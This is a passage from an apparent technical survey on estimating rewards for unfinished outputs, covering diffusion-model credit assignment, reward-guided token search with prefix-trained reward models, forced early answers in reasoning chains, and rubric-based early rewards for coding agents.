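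Using stored predictions avoids extra generation, but the method still has to score the fillings and compute their probabilities under the current model. Oba and colleagues' code ran at about 0.4 times the speed of diffu-GRPO. On Sudoku, DiSPO still overtook diffu-GRPO within the same training time.

### Crediting an interval of generation

To compute their denoising process reward, Xie and colleagues continue generation gradually from an intermediate text. This takes more model calls than a one-step completion but lets the model take earlier words into account when it fills in later ones. They define an interval's contribution as the accuracy of answers continued from its end minus the accuracy of answers continued from its start. The full version of the reward adds up these contributions over all intervals of a run.

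To save time, the practical version always starts the interval at the completely blank text. Training has already generated answers from there, so only the continuations from one randomly chosen intermediate text are new. The reward is

R_process = accuracy from x_t − accuracy from the blank text.

This is an estimate of how much the value has risen since the start. The method adds it to an answer's advantage only if that advantage is already positive.

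Suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt are correct. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If 75% of the continuations from its intermediate text are correct, the advantage rises by 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, to 1.15. If only 25% are correct, it falls by 0.05, to 0.65. The update therefore favors correct answers whose intermediate text made success more likely. An incorrect answer gets no bonus, even if its intermediate text was promising.

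Xie and colleagues applied this to LLaDA with diffu-GRPO. With 256-token answers, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 52.0% on Countdown, from 12.9% to 20.3% on Sudoku, from 79.8% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 37.2% to 40.0% on MATH500. On MATH500, however, accuracy fell from 33.2% to 32.0% with 128-token answers and from 39.2% to 38.4% with 512-token answers.

On Countdown, the full version reached 59.4% at 256 tokens but took 6.23 seconds per training iteration. The practical version took 3.42 seconds, compared with 3.19 for diffu-GRPO alone. Adding the process reward to all answers, including those with negative advantages, gave only 41.4%. The estimate was too noisy with a single continuation, and three or more worked much better.

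The process reward also improved one-step completions, although Xie and colleagues did not train on them. When the model filled all remaining blanks at once halfway through a 128-token Countdown answer, its accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 6.6% after training with diffu-GRPO. This may be because the reward favors runs that reach a promising text early.

Oba and colleagues list results for both methods. Averaged over the three lengths, DiSPO scored 31.4% on Sudoku and the process reward scored 19.6%. On the other tasks, DiSPO's lead was at most one point. The comparison is rough because the two methods use different amounts of computation.

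### Methods from late 2026

Two papers from October 2026 assign credit without scoring one-step completions. *ForkGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses several uncertain points along an answer and generates multiple full continuations from each. The average reward of these continuations estimates the value of each point, and the change in value from one point to the next gives the credit for the text between them. During training, the model generates text from left to right, so it must settle uncertain words before generating the words that follow. The method scored an average of 0.75 points higher over four benchmarks than the same kind of training without these continuations. The gain is modest, but the value estimates avoid the errors of one-step completions.

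The other paper, *DTCA* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), measures how much a newly filled word raises the model's confidence about the remaining blanks, without using continuations or completions. It adds up the probability of the most likely word for each remaining blank. The new word's contribution is the increase in this sum, or zero if the sum falls. In the city example, filling in Paris raises the highest probability for the country from 0.6 to 1, a contribution of 0.4. Filling in Spain raises the highest probability for the city from 0.4 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.1.

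*DACA-GRPO* (2026) earlier proposed a related signal based on how much the predictions for the remaining blanks change from one step to the next.

Measuring every word's contribution during training would take many extra model calls. DTCA therefore measures contributions once, on sample answers, and averages them by part of speech. Verbs contributed most on average, followed by nouns and proper nouns, while words such as "the" and "of" contributed little. DTCA turns these averages into weights between 0.8 and 1.2, which adjust how strongly the final reward affects each word. It also uses the weights to choose steps for the update, preferring those where the model filled in words with low confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced this preference in RLDF, the method on which DTCA builds. A further adjustment limits changes in the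 entropy of the model's predictions.

The table gives LLaDA's accuracy in percent at each answer length.

| Method | MATH500, 128 | MATH500, 256 | MATH500, 512 | GSM8K, 128 | GSM8K, 256 | GSM8K, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| RLDF | 36.2 | 41.2 | 42.6 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| DTCA without word weights in the credit | 36.2 | 39.4 | 41.2 | 77.1 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
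| DTCA without entropy adjustment | 37.4 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| DTCA | 39.8 | 43.2 | 44.0 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

The full method did best in every column. Without the entropy adjustment, it was slightly better than RLDF on short and medium answers but worse on the longest ones, so the improvement seems to require both parts. Surprisingly, weights within 20% of 1, assigned only by part of speech, add two to four points. Repeated training runs would show how much of this gain is due to chance.

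These accuracies are not directly comparable with those of EGSPO-SA. When testing, Chen and colleagues filled one token per step, while Kunde and colleagues filled two with LLaDA. This probably explains most of the difference between their scores for the untrained model on GSM8K at 256 tokens (83.2% and 76.7%, respectively).

DTCA's signal measures the model's confidence, which can rise after a wrong word as well as a right one. If the question asked for a city in Spain, filling in Paris could still make the model more certain about the country. Only the final reward determines whether the update makes Paris more or less likely. Chen and colleagues tested DTCA only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether confidence would also work better than one-step completions on Sudoku and Countdown, where those completions helped most consistently.

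## Scoring half a text with a reward model made for whole texts

An ordinary language model doesn't produce a prediction of its finished answer along the way, but every word it has written so far will stay in that answer. A simple way to forecast the final reward is therefore to give the prompt and the text so far to an ordinary reward model and use its score as the estimate. Each estimate takes one pass through the reward model and no further generation.

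A prefix has none of the blur of a predicted clean image, and its words, unlike those of a one-step completion, were chosen in sequence and usually fit together. But it is hard to score because the reward model was trained on comparisons of complete answers, and a prefix may stop in the middle of a sentence.

### Guidance at every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied this shortcut at every token. Their method, whose name stands for "alignment as reward-guided search", leaves the language model unchanged. Each step works as follows:

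1. Take the k tokens that the language model considers most likely to come next.
2. Append each of them to the text so far, and score the k resulting prefixes with the reward model.
3. Add the weighted reward to the token's log-probability.
4. Choose the token with the highest total, or sample in proportion to the exponentials of the totals.

In symbols, a candidate token v gets the score

log π(v | x, y) + w · r(x, y, v),

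where x is the prompt, y is the text so far, r is the reward model and w is the weight. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and their prefixes score 1 and 2, the totals with w = 1 are 0.49 and 0.80, so the less likely token wins.

ARGS resembles the exact rule for steering a generator, which multiplies each probability by exp(V_soft/β), but it uses the reward of the prefix in place of the soft value, with w = 1/β. It would sample from the ideal distribution if the prefix's reward equaled its soft value.

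Khanov and colleagues report an average reward 19.56% higher than that of greedy generation without guidance. GPT-4 judged the guided answers better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons. The method remains a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it with k = 25.

Its main practical drawback is the number of reward-model calls. With k = 10, a summary of 60 tokens needs about 600.

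### Why the scores can be arbitrary

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that nothing in a reward model's usual training determines its scores for prefixes. For each pair of answers, training minimizes

−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ),

where both answers are complete. The score of a prefix does not appear in this loss. Their first theorem concludes that a reward model trained in this way may give a prefix any score at all.

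In the proof, the score of a text is the sum of rewards for its individual tokens. Comparisons of whole texts constrain only the total. A total of 2 over four tokens could come from four rewards of 0.5, or from three zeros and a final 2, and the loss would be the same.

In an invented example of what this means for guidance, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and three reward models agree on both complete answers.

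| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital." | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Sydney is the capital." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Canberra" | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| "Sydney" | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

All three models have a training loss of 0.127 on this pair. Suppose a language model starts with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. Sampling with ARGS and w = 1 raises the probability of "Canberra" to 80% with Model 1, leaves it at 60% with Model 2 and cuts it to 0.05% with Model 3. Model 2 matches the example from Rashid and colleagues, in which the whole reward falls on the last token, so the guidance has no effect until then.

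They also tested a real reward model. They took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people then chose the more promising text in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs but only on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than guessing. Each figure is based on about ten pairs, or fewer after ties were removed, so the test is weak evidence.

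The theorem describes what training permits, but real reward models rarely behave like Model 3. In the same paper, ARGS raised the average reward of summaries from −0.11 to 1.57, which would have been unlikely if the prefix scores were arbitrary.

There are several likely reasons for this. A reward model uses the same weights for a prefix as for a whole text, so it can detect a rude or irrelevant sentence in either. Its training data include short answers, and a prefix that ends at a full stop looks much like one of them. The prefix also remains in the finished text and contributes to the final score.

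### Measurements that seem to disagree

How well prefix scores predict final scores therefore has to be measured. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) found a strong relationship, while *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu et al., 2024) found almost none. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) instead measured how often the prefix of the preferred answer in a dataset scores higher than the prefix of the rejected one.

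Two of the studies use HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. The other uses AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

| Study | Texts | Reward model | Cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quamar and colleagues | Answers by Llama-3.1-8B to 50 HH-RLHF prompts, at most 128 tokens | DeBERTa-v3-large | First block of 32 tokens | Pearson 0.51, tau 0.42 |
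| Quamar and colleagues | Same | Same | Third block | Pearson 0.97, tau 0.84 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers to one AlpacaFarm prompt, at most 192 tokens | A 7-billion-parameter Llama model | One third of the length | Barely any correlation |
| Xie and colleagues | Pairs of answers from HH-RLHF | Ordinary reward models | 5 tokens | Correct order in 57% of pairs |
| Xie and colleagues | Same | Same | 50 tokens | Correct order in 60% of pairs |

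Part of the rise from 0.51 to 0.97 is trivial, because a longer prefix is a larger share of the text being scored at the end. In the toy model of Cheshmi and colleagues, which adds up independent token scores, cutting a 128-token answer after 32, 64 and 96 tokens would give correlations of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87. The 0.51 measured for the first block is almost exactly what we would expect if the reward model scored only the words so far, without predicting what would follow.

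The value for the third block is higher than in the toy model, but the length limit may explain this. An answer that ends before token 96 is already complete at the third cut, so its early and final scores are identical. An answer that reaches token 128 stops there even if it is unfinished, so its "final" score may be the score of a prefix.

Pooling answers to different prompts can also inflate the correlation, as it can for images. If the early and final scores are each the sum of a shared prompt effect and an independent error of the same variance, their correlation is 0.5, even though the early score can't predict which of two answers to the same prompt will be better. Quamar and colleagues used 50 prompts, so pooling may account for part of their result. Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by using one prompt, but that prompt may be unusual.

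The two tests also differ in what the answers have to achieve. Many HH-RLHF prompts ask for something harmful, and the first few words of an answer often show whether the model will refuse, which may determine much of the final score. The first sentence of an explanation of a statistical formula determines much less of its score.

### Large swings within one answer

Qiu and colleagues also tracked the scores of individual answers sentence by sentence, using Llama3-8B and the reward model FsfairX on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts. The scores rose and fell sharply. In one answer about estimating variance, the score fell by 6.13 points at a sentence announcing "the following formula". It rose by 0.56 points with the formula and by another 4.12 when the explanation of the symbols began.

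The listed changes add up to 0.1 after the sentence that announced the formula and 10.2 by the end of the text. This was the best of several answers to the prompt, but a search that compared scores too early might have discarded it.

The drop would make sense if the answer ended at the colon and never gave the formula. But the language model will almost certainly write the formula next, so the value of the prefix, as a forecast of the final score, should hardly change. An ordinary reward model isn't trained to make this forecast, because its training texts were all meant to be complete.

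Such swings are compatible with a positive correlation across many answers. A tau of 0.42 means that the early scores put about 71% of pairs in the right order and 29% in the wrong one, so many answers should have a poor early score and a good final one. Swings matter less if they affect all candidates at once. They matter most when a cut after a fixed number of tokens ends one answer at a full stop and another just after a colon.

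Qiu and colleagues tried cutting texts only at natural breaks. They ended each prefix where the language model was very uncertain about the next token, which tends to mark the end of a unit of meaning. The correlation between the prefix's score and the final score rose slightly but stayed very weak.

The same problem can occur at the end of a text. The answer about variance breaks off at "The sum of the squared differences", and this fragment raised the score by 4.47 points, the largest gain in the answer. Some of the mismatch between early and final scores may therefore come from unreliable final scores.

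### Prefix scores in a search

Correlations matter mainly because methods such as Speculative Rejection use early scores to decide which answers to continue. Two experiments compared searches guided by prefix scores with the simplest alternative, best-of-N sampling, which generates N whole answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Quamar and colleagues built each answer from four blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, they sampled several continuations, kept the one whose prefix scored highest and continued from there. With 30 samples per block, Llama-3.1-8B's answers on HH-RLHF beat unguided answers 76% of the time, according to GPT-4.1. The best of 30 whole answers, which took the same number of generated tokens, beat them 69% of the time. When they drew 64 samples for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8 for the next three, the blockwise win rate rose to 81%.

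The early blocks probably deserve more samples because the candidates differ most there. The variance of the reward scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. (Quamar and colleagues call their scorers process reward models, a name usually reserved for models trained to judge intermediate steps. The DeBERTa model in this experiment is an ordinary one that learned from human preferences.)

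Qiu and colleagues got a less encouraging result on AlpacaFarm. Their search used an ordinary reward model to choose the best prefixes at each of several stages, then generated four continuations of each. At equal computation, it won only 51% to 53% of direct comparisons with best-of-N, for maximum answer lengths from 192 to 768 tokens. Searching over prefixes was thus about as effective as generating more whole answers.

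The same search did better with a score that does not come from an ordinary reward model. It uses a second language model, π*, that has been through preference training, and compares it with the original model π:

Σ_k (1/k) · log [ π*(y_k) / π(y_k) ].

Here y_k is the k-th token, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A term is positive if preference training made that token more likely, and the factor 1/k gives the first tokens the most weight. With this score, the search won 64% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 62% at 384, but only 51% at 768. Qiu and colleagues note that the score can compare only prefixes of equal length.

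### Giving a prefix the label of its whole text

The most direct repair is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues call their version PARGS. They cut both answers of a human comparison at the same token i and assume that the prefix of the better answer is also the better prefix. The loss becomes

−log σ( r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser) ).

DRM, the image model described earlier, learned from noisy pictures in the same way. The label is often wrong as a judgment of the prefix itself, since the better answer may have had the worse opening. But with enough data, the errors average out into something useful. Rashid and colleagues prove that for two prefixes p and q, an ideal model then satisfies

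σ( r(p) − r(q) ) = probability that a text starting with p beats a text starting with q,

where the probability refers to the texts in the dataset. The score has become a forecast. It predicts how texts with this opening usually fare in the data, which may come from quite different language models than the one that will finish the prefix.

In practice, few long prefixes occur more than once in a dataset, so the model has to generalize from similar ones. Training on every prefix would also take too long. A random sample of prefixes one and a half times the size of the original dataset worked about as well on summaries as one three times its size.

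The table gives average rewards from a separate reward model trained on whole texts. ARGS chooses the highest-scoring token at each step, so the fairest comparison is with the greedy version of PARGS. UltraFeedback is another set of general instructions.

| Task and language model | No guidance | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, sampled | Best of 10 whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
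| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries. On dialogue, it made no difference to greedy generation, and the sampled version's small lead could easily be due to chance. Choosing among ten whole answers worked far better than either method on dialogue and UltraFeedback, but required generating ten times as much text.

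### Giving a prefix the score of its best extension

Most of the same researchers later criticized their own repair. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a prefix can get a low score merely because the dataset contains bad continuations of it.

In their example, the best possible answer starts with p and beats an answer that starts with q. Two poor answers also start with p, and both lose to the answer that starts with q. Texts that start with p therefore win one of three comparisons, so the ideal PARGS model scores p 0.69 points below q, even though only p can lead to the best answer.

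They propose to score a prefix by the best whole text that could follow it. Finding this text directly would mean searching through an astronomical number of continuations. Their method, FaRMA, instead trains the score V to satisfy a condition that involves only one more token:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens v of V(prefix followed by v).

If this condition holds at every step, each prefix of the best complete text gets the same score as the complete text. Training alternates between the usual loss on pairs of whole answers and a penalty of half the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. FaRMA's network outputs a score for every possible next token at once, so computing the maximum takes one pass. An ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for each token in the vocabulary.

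In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix can score higher than a prefix of the best answer. In practice, scores contain errors, and choosing the highest-scoring continuation tends to favor one whose score is too high. If 1,000 continuations are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average.

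A more basic concern is that even a perfect best-extension score would be similar for many good and bad prefixes, because nearly every opening has some excellent continuation. An answer that begins with a false statement can go on to correct it, and the score would reflect that possibility however unlikely the language model is to write the correction.

### When the average and the best extension disagree

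Rashid and colleagues also argue against scoring by the average, using two prefixes as an example. Prefix A leads to a final reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and prefix B always leads to 4. The table compares several ways of scoring them. For the row on inherited labels, I assume that the dataset has the same mix of endings and that the text with the higher reward always wins.

| Score | Prefix A | Prefix B | Preferred prefix |
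|---|---|---|---|
| Value (average final reward) | 0 | 4 | B |
| Inherited labels | A wins half of the comparisons | B wins half of the comparisons | Neither |
| Best extension | 6 | 4 | A |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 | A |
| Soft value, β = 10 | 1.70 | 4 | B |

When prefix A wins, it wins by only 2 points, and when it loses, it loses by 10. Inherited labels still rank the prefixes equally because they record which one won but not by how much.

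Whether A or B is the better choice depends on how the rest of the text is generated. If the language model finishes it without further guidance, A gives an average reward of 0, and B is clearly better. If the method keeps steering and can reliably avoid the bad ending, A is better. Rashid and colleagues regard the preference for B as a mistake because A can lead to the best answer, but this is true only in the second case. The soft value covers both cases. It is higher for A when β is below about 3 and higher for B above that, because a small β means strong guidance, which makes it sensible to count on a good ending.

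ARGS and its successors keep steering at every token, which is an argument for scoring a partial text by its best extension. The FaRMA experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 summaries and Pythia-2.8B for 50 dialogues, and their results fit this argument. One of the baselines, controlled decoding, trains a value predictor from rollouts.

| Method | What the prefix score estimates | Summary reward | Minutes | Dialogue reward | Minutes |
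|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | Nothing definite | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | Chance of winning in the data | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | Value | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| FaRMA | Best extension | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |

Of the methods in the table, FaRMA had the highest rewards and was by far the fastest guided one, since it calls its reward model once per token instead of ten times. Its lead on summaries is well beyond the standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19, but its lead over PARGS on dialogue is too small to be certain. Another guided method, CARDS, which resamples whole segments of text until the reward model accepts them, scored 1.92 on dialogue, higher than FaRMA. On summaries it scored 1.73, lower than FaRMA, and it took three to four times as long on both tasks. The methods also differ in network design and training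 data, so the experiment doesn't prove that the best extension is the better target. PARGS was only slightly ahead of ARGS on summaries here, whereas it had a clear lead with GPT-2.

### Training for consistency with a reference model

The third repair, SP-PRM, starts from a requirement that Xie and colleagues call score consistency. If one whole answer scores at least as high as another, then each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They argue that a reward model with this property would lead a token-by-token search to the best answer.

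In the example with two prefixes, this requirement forces A and B to have equal scores. A must score at least as high as B because 6 is more than 4, and B must score at least as high as A because 4 is more than −6. A search that breaks the tie in favor of B will miss the best answer. Since most prefixes can end well or badly, perfect consistency would force ties almost everywhere.

Xie and colleagues identify a different problem. They found that the order required by score consistency often contradicts a direct judgment of the prefixes, for which they used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of people. Training for consistency alone might therefore teach the model to reward openings that read badly. SP-PRM tries to balance the two aims:

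1. Cut both answers of a human comparison at several random positions.
2. Score each pair of prefixes with a second reward model, the reference.
3. Discard the pair if the reference prefers the prefix of the rejected answer.
4. Give the remaining pairs a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference's preference.
5. Train on these pairs with the same loss as PARGS.

The entropy is high when the reference gives each prefix close to a 50% chance of being preferred. If the two prefixes' scores differ by 0.5 points, the better one has a 62% chance and the weight is 1.5. If they differ by 3 points, the chance is 95% and the weight is 5.2. The scores of longer prefixes usually differ more, so longer prefixes tend to get more weight.

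The resulting score partly predicts which text will win and partly grades the text so far, because the model is trained only on pairs in which the eventual winner already looked better at the cut. It is never trained on an answer that starts badly and recovers, like the explanation of variance. The reference is also an ordinary reward model scoring prefixes, which is the practice the repair was meant to replace. Xie and colleagues defend this choice by reporting that such models agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length they tested.

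They tried SP-PRM in several kinds of search. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated guided answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF at least as good as unguided ones. The middle column leaves out the reference model, which reduces the method to inherited labels.

| Search | Ordinary reward model | Inherited labels only | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, token by token | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
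| Beam search over longer chunks | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Best of 64 whole answers | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

Inherited labels alone made every search in the table worse, whereas PARGS matched or improved on ARGS in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the guided model answers a request for a recipe with fragments such as "Stir stir stir." It is unclear why the two groups got such different results, but the simple repair evidently does not work in every setting.

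Some of SP-PRM's gains may come from further training on relevant comparisons rather than from better prefix scores. In the last row, best-of-N sampling gained as much as the searches that use prefixes, even though it scores only finished answers and so cannot benefit from better prefix scores.

SP-PRM also made the scores only slightly more consistent. After training, the first 50 tokens of the preferred answer scored higher than those of the other answer in about 65% of pairs, up from 60%. Much of the remaining disagreement may be unavoidable, because the first 50 tokens often do not determine which full answer will be preferred.

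On GSM8K math problems, the effect of guidance depended on the kind of search. ARGS with an ordinary reward model lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 61.5% to 55.0%, and with SP-PRM it reached only 61.0%. Beam search that, like ARGS, worked token by token raised accuracy to 63.5% with the ordinary reward model and 66.0% with SP-PRM. Beam search over longer chunks did slightly better, reaching 65.5% and 68.0% respectively, perhaps because a longer chunk can contain a complete step that the reward model can judge.

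## Predicting the result of unfinished reasoning and agent runs

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but one can stop it partway, make it answer from what it has written so far, and score that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought after each sentence and compared these early answers with the final one to test whether the reasoning affects the result. Later papers use early answers to estimate the final reward.

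### Forcing an early answer

A forced answer takes four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning at the chosen point.
2. Add the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "the final answer is".
3. Let the model complete the answer, which usually takes only a few tokens.
4. Check the answer. For a less noisy score, repeat step 3 several times and average.

If the right answer is known, as it often is in training, one can skip the sampling and read off the probability that the model gives to it. *TreeHCA* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools over several turns, computes

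ℓ(h) = (1/J) · Σ_j log π(y_j | h, instruction, y_1 … y_{j−1}),

where h is the history so far, the instruction asks for an answer, and y_1 to y_J are the tokens of the right answer. A turn's score is ℓ after the turn minus ℓ before it. If the score is negative, the turn made the right answer less likely, and the method collects alternatives from the point before it.

*CIGPO* (2026) uses the same difference as a reward for each turn, but computes it with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure stays fixed while the agent changes. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the current model and takes the change in the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which gives less credit for early progress, when the probability is still low. If a document raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.01 to 0.04, the natural logarithm rises by 1.39, the same as for a rise from 0.2 to 0.8, but the probability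 rises by only 0.03 instead of 0.6.

### Rewarding progress between forced answers

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, built a training method on forced answers. They split the chain of thought into episodes, which end where the model breaks off with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Let J(c) be the average accuracy of forced answers after the text c. The progress of an episode z is then

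J(c followed by z) − J(c),

and meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) maximizes the final reward plus a weight α times the progress of the episodes.

The aim is to minimize cumulative regret, which is the gap between the best achievable accuracy and the accuracy of the forced answers, summed over episodes. If perfect accuracy is achievable and a run's forced answers are right 20%, 80% and 90% of the time after successive episodes, its regret is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1. A run with 20%, 20% and 90% has a regret of 1.7, although both runs end with the same accuracy.

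Adding up the gains over a whole run would not distinguish these two, because the total always equals the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, here 0.7. Qu and colleagues therefore take the text before each episode as given and reward the episode only for its own gain.

The reinforcement-learning version works as follows:

1. Generate reasoning up to a randomly chosen episode boundary.
2. From there, sample several completions. Half must answer immediately, and half may go on reasoning.
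3. Score all the answers, and compute advantages within this group.

If two of four immediate answers and all four longer completions are right, the group's mean reward is 0.75. Before scaling, the longer completions have an average advantage of +0.25 and the immediate answers −0.25, so the update favors further reasoning. If the immediate answers and longer completions are equally accurate, the update favors neither.

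A second version uses imitation instead of a policy gradient. It samples 20 forced answers at each boundary, keeps the reasoning up to the boundary where those answers are most accurate, and trains the model to imitate that reasoning if a correct answer follows.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five sets of mathematics problems. Both starting models have 1.5 billion parameters.

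| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO on final rewards | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 50.8 | |
| MRT | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues emphasize that MRT's gain is two to three times that of GRPO, but its lead is only about one point. They argue that gains should be small because both models had already been trained extensively. GRPO also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy. However, the extra forced answers make training take more compute, and the comparison does not equalize training compute.

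CMU-AIRe, the group that publishes MRT's code, later tried giving each episode its own reward during training. Its method, *MRT online*, samples four forced answers at each episode boundary. The resulting model improved on the untrained R1-Distill model by 0.62 points, compared with 0.48 for GRPO and 1.20 for the version of MRT with a single bonus at the end of the run. CMU-AIRe attributes the disappointing result to noise, which is plausible. If the true accuracy is 50% both before and after an episode, the difference between two averages of four answers still has a standard deviation of 0.35. With 20 answers in each average, it would be 0.16.

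### Lucky guesses and hidden progress

The accuracy of forced answers is the value of stopping now, whereas a surrogate reward should estimate the value of continuing. More samples do not fix this mismatch. The invented run below shows how far the two values can differ on a question with four options.

| Reasoning so far | Forced accuracy | Gain | Value of going on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | | 0.50 | |
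| Rules out a wrong approach | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Sets up the right equation | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Solves the equation | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Setting up the equation almost determines the outcome, but it gets no credit for progress because the model cannot yet state the answer. The routine calculation that follows gets almost all the credit, and ruling out a wrong approach even gets a penalty.

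*Thought Anchors* (2025) found a similar pattern in real runs. It made the model answer 100 times at each sentence and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. Calculations caused the largest shifts, but earlier sentences may already have determined what the model would calculate.

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut chains of thought at several points and compared one answer forced immediately with eight free continuations. For Qwen3-32B on MATH500, after 10% of the chain, the forced answer was correct on only 34% of problems, while at least six of the eight continuations were correct on about 70%. The gap shrank to less than five percentage points by 70% of the chain.

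Some of their examples look like the invented run. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model gave a forced answer of 50 instead of −50 until 80% of the chain, although all eight continuations from the 10% mark were correct. On another problem, which applies f(x) = 2^x four times and takes a square root, the forced answer was the intermediate result 4 instead of 256.

The size of the gap depends on the phrase used to force the answer, and ranged from 39 to 94 points across five phrases. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when cut off very early, keep reasoning in the answer section. Their forced answers then depend on more than the reasoning before the cut. To make the interruption less abrupt, Qu and colleagues use a longer prompt in which they tell the model that time is up and ask for its best answer.

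The table's first row shows how the opposite error can occur. Without reasoning, a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a single forced answer is a lucky guess, it scores 1, and the reasoning that follows can then earn only zero or negative progress. Averaging several answers brings the starting score down to 0.25, but this doesn't help if the model makes the same correct guess every time.

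Such stable guesses are common. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the model's guess before any reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that forced answers to forecasting questions matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. When the answer doesn't change, careful reasoning and empty filler both count as no progress. This is acceptable for shortening unnecessary reasoning, but it doesn't help a model learn to reason better.

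Many answer changes are soon reversed. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues counted about three brief flips per chain, where the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. A flip away from the right answer produces a loss and then an equal gain, and both are probably noise. Datta and colleagues filter out these flips by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences.

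### Contextual Early Reward

Forcing an early answer works poorly for software agents. In 500 runs by Qwen 3.5 9B on SWE-bench Verified, the median first edit came at step 22. If the agent had to stop at step 20, it would submit an unchanged program in more than half of the runs and fail the tests. Measuring the probability of the right answer doesn't work well either, because many different patches can fix the same bug.

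Contextual Early Reward (CER), from September 2026, instead judges how the agent has worked so far. It is the method behind the scores for unfinished coding runs that Yao and colleagues used. A language model acts as judge and scores each run against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular task and stage. In training, the procedure is:

1. Before training, collect finished runs on the training tasks, with their test results.
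2. Have a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write criteria that separate good runs from bad ones. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 and a weight.
3. Adjust the weights so that the total scores rank the old runs in the same order as their test results, even when the individual scores contain small errors.
4. During training, generate a group of eight new runs for a task and stop all of them at step 40.
5. Have a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, score each run on every criterion, and take the weighted average.
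6. If the scores in the group are nearly equal, discard the group. Otherwise subtract the group's mean score from each score, and use the results as advantages.

Suppose the criterion for finding the cause of the bug has weight 3 and the one for testing the fix has weight 1. If a run's scores on them, rescaled to between 0 and 1, are 0.75 and 0.25, its weighted average is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.625. If the group's mean is 0.5, the run's advantage is 0.125.

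Step 3 raised the share of held-out pairs of old runs placed in the right order from 66.4% to 72.9%. This figure may be too optimistic for new runs, because the weights were fitted to other pairs of the same runs. On new runs during training, agreement with the tests was lower, at the roughly 60% of pairs mentioned earlier.

### Accuracy at different cut-offs

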